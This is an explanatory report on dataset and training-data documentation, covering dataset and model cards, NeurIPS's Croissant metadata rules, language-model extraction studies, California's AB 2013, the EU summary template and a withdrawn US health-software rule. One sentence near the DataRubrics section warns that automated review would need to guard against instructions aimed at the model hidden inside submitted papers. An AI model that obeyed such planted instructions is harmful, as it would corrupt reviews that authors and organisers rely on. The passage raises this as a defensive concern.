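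Rondina and colleagues read only each dataset's download page. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the Docs*, searched more widely, looking through the websites, research papers, code repositories and data files of nine hand-picked voice datasets that differed in purpose and origin. They marked each item "yes", "no" or "implied". Eight datasets gave the speakers' gender, but only two gave accents, one gave ages, one gave nationalities and none covered education. Nine datasets cannot represent the whole field, but the gaps matter because speech recognition works less well for some accents and ages than for others.

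Reid and Williams also interviewed 13 practitioners. One had worked with a popular dataset for some time before listening to the recordings and realising that "these are only North American voices". The accompanying paper said so, but the practitioner had not relied on it. An auditor would mark this item as present only if they read the paper as well as the download page.

### Popularity and complete cards

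Yang and colleagues found that datasets with something in their cards received 95.0% of all downloads, and that the most popular datasets had the fullest cards. This does not show that a good card brings users. Popularity could instead lead to better cards, because people other than a dataset's creators can edit its card, and they are more likely to improve it when thousands of developers use the dataset. Funding could also explain both, since a well-funded laboratory can afford to build a dataset that people want and to pay someone to describe it.

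Yang and colleagues also trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card. When they deleted the section on how to use the dataset, the predicted downloads fell by 1.85%, which they describe as the section's impact. But they didn't change any published cards, and the model had learned only which words appear on popular datasets' cards, so the result is again an association between a card's text and downloads.

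Newer research on models has the same difficulty. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the bottom 80%. The popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers. But model size and the number of files in the main folder also helped predict popularity, and adding files is unlikely to attract users. The sample also excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed more than 90% of those that had passed the earlier filters. To separate cause from association, researchers have to change some cards and leave others alone, as Liang and colleagues did in a small trial of added model cards, with mixed results.

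### Matching model cards to NIST's outline

In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (April 2026), Bajcsy and Keyrouz compared model cards with the outline NIST had published in September 2025. They downloaded 1,576,152 cards from Hugging Face, where about 754,000 of the 2.3 million models had no card.

Under one of the two measures of alignment, a card matched if at least one of its headings overlapped sufficiently with one of NIST's. This test is very lenient, since a card with a single heading called "Evaluation" could pass. Even so, only 56% of 39 highly popular models and 35% of a broader sample of 92 had a heading that matched the dataset template.

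For the text, they counted how many of the words in NIST's templates appeared in each card. They then ranked the models by this count and by downloads, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Group | Models with cards | Correlation with downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100,000th model, ordered by downloads | 16 | 0.31 |
| Models with the most downloads or likes | 39 | −0.04 |
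| Equal numbers from five bands of downloads | 92 | 0.33 |

Despite the huge collection of cards, these correlations therefore rest on fewer than 150 models. The result for 16 models could easily be chance. The result for 92 models probably isn't, but the correlation is weak. Sampling equally from each band also gives very popular models more weight than they have on the site. Likes helped determine which models went into the popular group, but all the reported correlations are with downloads.

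A bigger problem with the word count is that a long card will share more words with the templates than a short one, regardless of content. "The licence permits commercial use" and "The licence does not permit commercial use" would score almost the same, while a card that used "weaknesses" instead of "limitations" would lose credit for a good answer. Bajcsy and Keyrouz acknowledge that requiring exact matches may have biased their results.

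The counting also seems faulty. They list 28 words from NIST's templates, including "available", "number" and "base", as absent from all 1.58 million Hugging Face cards. It is hard to believe that words this common never appear.

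## A conference requirement and a machine-readable format: NeurIPS and Croissant

Rondina and colleagues found that dataset creators tend to supply whatever information has a fixed place on a repository's page. A conference has more power over creators than a repository does, because it can reject their papers. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, has used this power since 2021. It first accepted documentation in almost any form, and now requires a file in Croissant, a machine-readable format.

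### From datasheets to a compulsory file

NeurIPS used to publish very little about data. In *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, Vanschoren counted only four papers with new datasets among 1,903 accepted papers. In 2021 he and others started a separate track for datasets and benchmarks.

In the track's first call for papers, NeurIPS (2021) required authors to document each new dataset and its intended uses in a separate PDF. It recommended datasheets, Nutrition Labels and data statements, among others, but its launch announcement (NeurIPS, 2021) let authors describe their data "to the best of their ability". The papers NeurIPS published varied in how thoroughly they did this. *CSMeD* (2023), on software that screens research papers for literature reviews, has a full datasheet in its appendix. The documentation entry in *Dungeons and Data* (2022), which presents data from the computer game NetHack,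 is one sentence pointing to the code repository and the appendices.

NeurIPS introduced Croissant gradually. One paragraph of the NeurIPS (2024) call encouraged authors to use the format, but another listed a link to a Croissant record among the things a submission "must include". In *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, the track's organisers, Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), later described this as encouragement and conceded that many authors had found the process burdensome.

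The following year, NeurIPS (2025) told authors to submit a Croissant file with the paper and to host the data where reviewers could get it without asking. Papers could be rejected without review if their authors did not give access. The call no longer mentioned datasheets. Authors could meet the new metadata rule with a file written mostly by software, and the Croissant fields on bias and limitations remained optional.

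NeurIPS closed that gap in 2026, when it also renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets". An early version of its instructions (NeurIPS, 2026) listed 20 Responsible AI fields for authors to fill in "where relevant". The final instructions (NeurIPS, 2026) have only eight, but these are required for every paper that contributes a dataset, and a paper that omits them may be rejected. The track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), explained the rule in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* on 4 May, two days before the paper deadline. Authors who had read the earlier instructions would have known it was coming.

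### What a Croissant record contains

A working group at MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, develops Croissant. According to *Croissant* (2024), repositories supported the format for hundreds of thousands of datasets by the end of 2024. A Croissant record is a text file that pairs standard field names with values. The names mostly come from Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines also use. NIST advises creators to publish machine-readable documentation but does not specify field names. Croissant specifies them, so a program can always find a dataset's licence under "license".

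Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Baker*, divide a record into four parts: general facts such as the name and licence, a list of files, the structure of the data inside them, and details for machine learning, such as which instances are for testing. The Responsible AI fields are an extension. Here is a shortened record for an imaginary set of flower photographs:

```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
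  "name": "Garden Flowers",
  "license": "CC-BY-4.0",
  "distribution": [{
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "flowers.csv",
    "contentUrl": "flowers.csv",
    "encodingFormat": "text/csv"
  }],
  "recordSet": [{
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "@id": "photographs",
    "field": [{
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "photographs/species",
      "dataType": "sc:Text",
      "source": {
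        "fileObject": {"@id": "flowers.csv"},
        "extract": {"column": "species"}
      }
    }]
  }],
  "rai:dataLimitations": "Six gardens in one city, May and June only. Not suitable for identifying wild plants.",
  "rai:dataBiases": "Roses make up 40% of the photographs.",
  "rai:hasSyntheticData": false
}
```

A program can use the entries under "distribution" and "recordSet" to find a table called flowers.csv and its text column, "species". (In Croissant, "field" also means a column of data.) Software can work out these entries from the files. The creator has to choose the licence and write the last three entries, because the table doesn't show that the photographs come from six gardens or that the dataset is a poor fit for wild plants.

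Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse generate the core fields when a creator uploads a dataset, but they sometimes get them wrong. Al Attrach and colleagues found identification numbers recorded as text and empty descriptions for medical waveform files such as heart traces. Hospitals often cannot upload patient data, so the team built Croissant Baker, a program that creates the record on the owner's computer. They tested it on 25 datasets from the 2025 NeurIPS track, and it produced valid records for 24. Its records agreed with the dataset creators' own on 97.9% of the data types compared. These results are good evidence that software can describe a dataset's structure, but the test did not cover descriptions of bias or limitations, which a person must still write.

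Authors fill in the eight compulsory Responsible AI fields as follows.

| Field | What the author provides |
|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps in coverage, quality problems and uses to avoid |
| Biases | Groups or situations that are over- or under-represented, and the likely effect on a model |
| Personal or sensitive information | Any details such as age, health or religion |
| Use cases | What the data are meant to measure, with evidence that they do, and the uses this supports |
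| Social impact | Possible benefits, harms and misuse, and any steps taken to reduce the risk |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no |
| Source datasets | Links to the datasets from which this one derives |
| Provenance activities | How people and software collected, cleaned and annotated the data |

The list is short, but it includes unsuitable uses, which Rondina and colleagues rarely found in dataset documentation, and its entry on use cases addresses the same issue as "construct validation" in NIST's framework. Neither this list of eight nor the earlier list of 20 has a field for consent or annotators' pay. Reviewers can refer a paper for an ethics review if they are unsure about consent, and authors may discuss it in the paper, but a developer who later downloads the dataset with its Croissant file may not see any of this.

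### Compliance and cost

The rule has worked fairly well for simple facts. Al Attrach and colleagues could retrieve a Croissant file for 426 of 497 accepted papers from 2025 (85.7%). NeurIPS found that 11.9% of that year's submissions lacked a licence in their metadata, 4.9% a description and 3.5% a web address. Most datasets on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag, by the count that Jewitt and colleagues cite. Some of the difference is surely because people who submit to NeurIPS have more reason to be careful than someone uploading a weekend project. Few authors used the Responsible AI fields, which were still optional.

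NeurIPS also surveyed authors and reviewers after the 2025 decisions. Of the 851 authors who replied, 82% said that hosting their data had gone smoothly and 16% reported difficulties. These included datasets of a terabyte or more, limits on upload and download speed, platforms that became unstable near the deadline, and complex datasets for which the automatic Croissant file failed. Much of the trouble came from storing large files, so the 16% doesn't measure problems with Croissant alone. About 63% of the authors thought the requirements were effective in raising standards.

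Each dataset needs its own record, which Al Attrach and colleagues say takes 15 to 30 minutes to write by hand. The automatic files remove most of that work. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long the Responsible AI fields take, but they should take much longer if the author has to find out who is missing from the data.

There is little sign that the rule drove authors away. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 1,820 in 2024 to 1,995 in 2025. Growth was much slower than the year before, when submissions nearly doubled from 987. The chairs think the track is maturing, though the extra work may have put some people off.

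Only 155 of the 2,680 reviewers answered the survey, so their views are weaker evidence. Among them, 69% found the new automated metadata reports useful, and 11% admitted judging the paper without looking at the dataset, relying only on the authors' descriptions.

For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) kept the automated reports, which cover whether links work and fields are present, and told reviewers to judge the content themselves. Reviewers should report empty or placeholder text, which can lead to a desk rejection. NeurIPS (2026) lists exceptions in its answers to authors' questions. If Croissant cannot describe a file type, authors may leave out the structure of the data. If they keep part of a dataset private for testing, they need to describe that part in the paper but not in the Croissant file.

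### The quality of NeurIPS dataset papers

Even before Croissant, NeurIPS authors seem to have documented some things better than researchers elsewhere. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares 232 dataset papers from the track with papers in data journals. About 61% of the NeurIPS papers reported how the authors validated their annotations, compared with 30% of the journal papers. NeurIPS's rules may not explain the difference, since machine-learning researchers depend on annotations and have good reason to discuss them anyway.

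*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) looked more critically at 60 datasets from 2021 to 2023, using standards from libraries and archives. It assessed 18 elements, including each dataset's purpose, collection and representativeness, and how easily others could find and reuse it. Each element passed or failed a minimum standard, and those that passed could earn further credit for excellence.

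They used the first 30 datasets to develop and test the method, then chose 30 more at random for the main assessment. The best of these met 86% of the minimum criteria and the worst met 39%. All had been through peer review under rules that required documentation, so reviewers had evidently applied those rules very unevenly. Two people scored each dataset and agreed closely, probably partly because they could discuss their differences and revise their scores.

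The documentation was weakest on environmental footprint, ethics and data management. The 2025 rules on hosting and metadata address much of the data management gap, and the Responsible AI fields address some of the ethics gap. None of the eight fields covers the energy used to make a dataset.

### CroissantMiner: what the papers contain

*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what authors could put in these fields. It presents a collection of 602 dataset papers, mostly about popular datasets on Hugging Face, with the information in each paper sorted into 10 core Croissant fields and the 20 Responsible AI fields that NeurIPS originally listed.

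The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the fields for every paper. Twenty-two volunteers then checked the answers for 102 of the papers against the text, but nobody checked the answers for the other 500. At least three volunteers rated each checked answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the majority rating was usually final.

On average, the papers documented 19.2 of the 30 fields. The average was 21.7 for the checked papers and 18.7 for the rest, but much of that gap may come from the method. Nearly a third of it comes from one field, which records whether the dataset is still being updated. That field is filled in for all the checked papers but only 8% of the unchecked ones, presumably because people supplied an answer where the model had left a blank.

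| Information | In the 102 checked papers | In the 500 unchecked papers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Biases | 74% | 49% |
| Social impact | 66% | 42% |
| Who the annotators were | 43% | 30% |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30% | 26% |
| When collection took place | 26% | 21% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |
| How the creators handled missing data | 13% | 5% |
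| How they filled in missing values | 4% | 2% |

Some blanks are reasonable, since a dataset with no missing values needs no account of how its creators filled them in, and many authors state the licence on the download page, which Arda and colleagues did not count. Omitting the collection period is harder to excuse, because every dataset has one and its creators must have known it. Arda and colleagues also counted any answer, however thin, so the 95% for limitations includes papers with a single vague sentence.

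### How well language models extract the information

Arda and colleagues then tested 24 systems on 88 of the checked papers. Each system had to fill in the 30 fields from each paper, leaving blank anything the paper did not mention. Fixed rules scored the core fields, and another language model scored the Responsible AI fields, with half marks for a near miss. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709 out of 1, and the worst scored 0.391.

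Arda and colleagues got the best results by giving the model the whole paper and asking for everything at once. They also tried four ways of splitting the job into steps, such as giving groups of fields to separate "specialists", but all four did worse with every model and cost 1.2 to 7.8 times as much. With Sonnet 4.6, the split methods left blank 10.9% to 14.8% of the Responsible AI answers that were in the paper, compared with 2.4% for a single reading. Often one specialist had found the information but put it in the wrong field.

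The original answers rarely contained made-up material. The volunteers found fault in 16.6% of their ratings of these answers. Of these faults, 43.0% were incomplete answers, 19.5% were in the wrong place and 9.7% were made up, so made-up material appeared in under 2% of all ratings. Some fields are also poorly defined. People could not agree whether a dataset's "publisher" was the website that hosted it, the conference or the authors' employer, and no model can answer such a question reliably.

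Newer models may well score higher, but they still could not extract details about personal information from a paper that does not mention it. The scores are also uncertain, because the model that marked the long answers agreed with human judges on only 71.5% of a difficult sample and was usually more lenient when they disagreed.

### Does automation remove the reflection?

Gebru and colleagues opposed automated datasheets because creators would no longer have to reflect on their work. One reply is that a system like CroissantMiner only collects what authors have already written. If they thought about their data's limitations while writing the paper, they gain nothing by copying the passage into a second document, which a program can do in seconds.

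This is convincing for information that is in the paper. But about 70% of the checked papers had nothing on personal or sensitive information, one of the eight subjects NeurIPS requires. A good extraction system leaves that field blank, which may prompt the author to go back to the data. However, NeurIPS lets authors use language models if they take responsibility for the result, so some will probably have a chatbot fill the blank with a general paragraph about privacy.

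Checking a draft also requires less independent thought than writing one. Arda and colleagues had people annotate ten of the papers again, starting from answers by GPT-5.4 instead of Sonnet 4.5. Measured against the new annotations, GPT-5.4's score on those papers rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. Some of this change reflects wording, because two correct answers can be worded differently, but it still suggests that people tend to accept the draft they are given. These annotators were trained volunteers whose only task was to find mistakes, so an author with a deadline that evening would probably change less.

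However, Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to reflect before collecting any data, whereas most authors presumably prepare a Croissant file when the paper is nearly finished. Writing every field by hand at that stage may produce a more honest account, but by then it is too late to change the sample. Knowing about the requirement could affect how people plan their next dataset, though no one appears to have studied this.

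A sensible division of the work would follow Croissant Baker, where every value comes either from the files or from a person. A language model could fill in the fields that the paper covers, with the supporting passage beside each answer, and leave the others for the author. Authors can already complete those in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, where they upload their file, see which fields are missing and get a prompt for each, including one about the conditions under which the dataset "is expected to fail".

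### DataRubrics: measuring quality as well as describing it

A complete Croissant file can still describe a bad dataset. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, make this their main objection to datasheets and conference checklists. A datasheet has open questions and no criteria for judging the answers, so two reviewers can read the same one and reach opposite conclusions. Checklists with "yes", "no" and "N/A" answers are easier to compare but don't show important differences, such as whether experts or a language model annotated the data. Winata and colleagues argue that without better criteria, busy reviewers rely on visible features, such as the number of instances or languages.

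Their alternative, DataRubrics, covers ten aspects of a dataset: its sources, annotators, originality, creation, usefulness for particular tasks, annotation guidelines, quality checks, human languages, other "languages" such as chemical notation, and code. For each aspect, a person or language model chooses from defined categories, cites the relevant part of the paper and gives a reason. The categories for quality checks, for example, include one expert, several experts, several non-experts, an AI model, an automatic process and no check. If the paper does not describe the people who did the checking, they count as non-experts.

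This is more precise than a datasheet, and the citations make a judgement easy to challenge. But assessors must rely "strictly on the content of the paper", so DataRubrics grades the authors' account of their work rather than the quality of the data. An assessor following these rules could not have found the duplicates in BookCorpus, because its creators had not reported them. Counting duplicates in the files, or rechecking a random sample of annotations, would come closer to what Winata and colleagues want.

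The categories are also harder to apply than they look. Experts assessed 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS track between 2022 and 2024, and a second expert checked each assessment. Winata and colleagues then re-examined 100 of these judgements with help from a language model and found that 26% were still wrong. Assessors had often mistaken human annotations for a model's, and the automatic assessments contained similar mistakes. Winata and colleagues take this as a reason to give reviewers help from models, but it is at least as good a reason not to reject a paper based on one category.

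They also found that accepted and rejected papers were about equally likely to have guidelines for data collection. They think this shows that NeurIPS's policy influences even rejected papers. It could equally mean that this part of the rubric has little to do with what reviewers value.

Scoring would create new incentives too. Once authors know that "several experts" looks better than "one non-expert", some will describe two graduate students as experts. A small dataset in a rare language may have only one qualified annotator, and would look worse than a large, carelessly made one with a dozen. Authors may also become less candid about flaws if admitting them lowers their score. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations, and a scoring system would need to do the same.

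Reviewers for the 2026 track could not have used the automated version, because NeurIPS forbids them to use language models, partly to keep submissions confidential. The organisers could run it themselves and attach the result to each paper, as they do with the metadata reports. They would then have to guard against instructions to the model hidden in papers, which NeurIPS already prohibits.

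## Laws that require training data to be described

Most commercial models never go through peer review, where a conference like NeurIPS can reject a paper, and their developers keep the training data secret. NIST's draft is voluntary, but California and the European Union now require these developers to describe their training data. The US government had a similar rule for health software but has decided to drop it.

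If a law requires a description, outsiders can cite it when the description is missing, but it does not let them check whether a published description is accurate. Bandy and Vincent could count the duplicates in BookCorpus because they had the files, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the data behind ChatGPT. Unless a court or regulator demands evidence, readers can judge only whether the description is complete and makes sense.

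A legal requirement also changes the writer's motives. Ideally, a dataset's creator writes the datasheet for people who might use the data, whereas a model's developer writes the legal summary, often about other people's datasets, and some of its readers may be considering a lawsuit. A sentence admitting that the data include copyrighted novels could end up in a complaint against the company. The safest summary for the developer is therefore truthful, covers every required subject, and is as general as the law allows.

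### Who must publish under California's AB 2013

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. According to Public.law's *Civil Code section 3111*, developers must post documentation about their training data on their websites before they offer Californians a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. The requirement covers both free and paid releases since the start of 2022.

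*California bill will require disclosures about data used in training AI models* (Jones Day, 2025) explains that "developer" includes anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies such a system. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that retraining or fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models that anyone can download, so a three-person company that adapts an open model to write recipes could have the same duty as OpenAI. It exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to fly aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

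The summary must cover 12 subjects, eight of which have at least a rough equivalent in the datasheet.

| What the developer must state | Closest datasheet question |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Who created the dataset, and how they acquired the data |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Why the dataset was created |
| Number of data points, as a range if necessary | How many instances there are |
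| Types of data | What an instance represents, and any annotations |
| Whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data | Licences and third-party restrictions |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | None |
| Whether they include personal information | Whether anyone could identify individuals |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | None |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | What the creator did to the raw data |
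| When collection took place, and whether it continues | Collection dates |
| When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| Whether development involved synthetic data | None |

The list mostly covers where the data came from and who owns it. It leaves out consent, sampling, known errors, uses the data is unsuited for, and how many people from each demographic group appear in the data. The developer of an image generator could address all 12 subjects without revealing whether most of the faces in its training data were white.

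As with the datasheet's consent question, some of the answers will be the same for nearly every large model, because any big collection of web pages contains copyrighted material and personal information.

The law calls for a "high-level summary" without defining the term. Conventus Law notes that the law also has no compliance mechanism and no provision on trade secrets. Penalties would have to come from other laws. Popular AI cites a legislative committee's analysis that named California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely source. It also reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the requirement.

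### What OpenAI and xAI have disclosed

According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary covers all the company's systems together and sorts the data into broad groups, namely public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. The summary from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, uses similarly broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material.

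A user can learn from these summaries that OpenAI trains on data from users, and an illustrator can use them to rule out a theory that depends on OpenAI collecting pictures in 2012. But the illustrator can't find out whether a particular drawing was in the data. A customer also can't tell how one model's training data differ from another's, because OpenAI groups its systems together.

It is unclear whether such broad categories satisfy the law, because no court has yet settled how much detail is enough. "Sources or owners of the datasets" could mean a list of names, but "high-level" suggests something less.

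### xAI's challenge

xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. It argues that the state is violating the First Amendment by compelling it to speak about how it builds Grok, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property. It says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect. It also considers the law too vague, because, as *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* explains, terms such as "high-level", "datasets" and "data point" have no definition.

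California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, and that they help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. Its lawyers say xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. In July 2026 they told the appeals court that the law advanced "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

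On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction that would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so even a ruling for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional. Developers must still comply in the meantime.

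Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI think xAI's argument about secrecy is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic have complied, apparently without revealing anything sensitive. That is a fair point about the law as companies currently apply it. But stressing that it wants only general descriptions makes the law easier for California to defend in court and makes it harder for the state to demand better summaries later. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

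### The European Commission's template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. This includes developers of open models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights. The Act's preamble says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

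Unlike California, the EU provides a form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, published on 24 July 2025. It has three sections. In the first, developers identify themselves and the model, then give the types and approximate amount of training data. They also number each version of the summary and link to earlier ones.

Developers report only very approximate amounts. For text, they choose from three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The German Commons, with about 155 billion tokens, would be in the same range as a collection 60 times its size.

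The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data sources in the template's second section and sets different levels of detail for different kinds of source.

| Source | What developers must name or confirm | What they may describe generally |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Each one that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets used for that type of data | Smaller datasets |
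| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether they have such licences, and for which types of data | No further description required |
| Other private datasets | Those already publicly known | The rest |
| Web pages they collected | Their crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The kinds of content and site |
| User data | Whether they used it | The products it came from |
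| Synthetic data | Models on the market that generated it | Other models that generated it |

Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. In the third section, developers explain how they complied when website owners refused data mining and how they removed illegal content.

The list of domains is the most useful part for rightsholders and goes well beyond what OpenAI published in California. A newspaper could check it for its own website. But a developer that collected pages from a million domains would name only 100,000 of them, and small sites are the most likely to be missing. Someone who posts photographs on a large shared platform might find the platform on the list and still not know whether the developer collected their photographs.

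The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the EU's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so ignoring the template carries a clearer risk than ignoring AB 2013.

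### Five early summaries

By January 2026 few developers had published a summary of their training data. Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web, model repositories and companies' legal pages, and found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four explicit summaries from smaller or more open projects, along with a Microsoft document that resembled the template. Companies could not yet be fined, because enforcement was still more than six months away. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements.

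The researchers scored the five documents on 242 points. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers how easily people can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
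| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The Apertus summary follows the template closely, fills in every field and marks the sections that do not apply. SmolLM3's is especially good on public datasets. Bielik's refers readers to separate papers for some of its sources, which lowered its score. In Microsoft's document, the answer to whether the company trained the model on public data is "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document has no section on user data. Microsoft did not label the file as its legal summary, so it may not have intended it as one.

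The scores are less precise than they look. Blankvoort and colleagues say each overall score is the average of the section scores. But their published section scores for usefulness average about 70% for SmolLM3 and 83% for Bielik, which would reverse the order of those two models. Apertus would still come first and Phi-4 last.

A developer can also score highly without revealing much, because the score measures whether the form was filled in properly. Bria AI says it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. Its summary therefore scored 100% for transparency on every kind of source, although a photographer could not use it to find out whose pictures the company had licensed. The researchers, like other readers of these documents, had no access to the training data, so their "correctness" score cannot establish that the answers are true.

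### The health software rule and its removal

Under the US rule on health software, by contrast, the description went to a product's users and did not have to be public. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", including the tool's funding, intended use, known risks and performance. Officials and journalists often called the list a nutrition label.

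Developers had to state which patients the training data included and excluded, how well the data represented different demographic groups, and how relevant the data were to the place where the tool would be used. A rural hospital with mostly elderly patients could then see whether a tool was trained on data from young people in a city. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU template requires developers to compare the training data with the place of use, though that comparison is probably the most useful thing a buyer could learn from a description of training data.

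ONC has now adopted its proposal to remove the requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* describes the original plan to cut 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and remove the source attributes. ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it cuts only 14 criteria. But it still removes the source attributes, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

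GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The requirement was therefore still formally in force in early December, with about three weeks left.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some commenters pointed out that the descriptions' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety.

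That objection is convincing, because a committee deciding whether to install a sepsis alert has time to study a training set, even if a doctor on a night shift does not. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions were useless, although it is less clear how often the committees consulted them. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers the whole rule and not just the source attributes.

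Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Hospitals that want the information will have to require it in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

### How much detail to require

The argument for secrecy is strongest for private data and for how a developer selects and mixes its sources. If rivals learned that a company had bought a particular archive of medical records, they could try to buy it too. They would learn much less from the name of a public dataset they already use. The Commission's template makes this distinction but AB 2013 does not, which makes it easier for xAI to claim that any honest answer would expose its methods.

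California legislators considered going further with AB 412, a bill that would have required developers to identify copyrighted works in their training data. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, Mullin (2025) welcomed the bill's delay in July 2025 on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that considered the bill a threat to small developers. Web pages do not reliably list who owns each paragraph and picture. A large company could pay people to identify the owners, while a small one might have to give up.

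Rightsholders can reply that a summary without names defeats its purpose. The EU wants the document to help them enforce their rights, and an author cannot enforce anything against "publicly available data". Researchers, meanwhile, complain that free-text answers are hard to compare. Blankvoort and colleagues found that even careful developers filled in the same template in different ways, and that the summaries took considerable effort to find. Fixed answer formats and a common place to publish would help researchers without exposing any more secrets. Researchers would also like to know whether the training data included the questions used to test a model, which neither law requires developers to report.

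A developer could give website owners more detail than the published list does. To work out its top 10% of domains, it has to measure how much it took from all of them. It could use the same figures to answer an owner who asks about one site, with little extra work and without showing rivals the full list. This would help the owner of a small blog, but not an illustrator whose drawings are on a platform with a million other artists, because the developer would have to search for the individual drawings.
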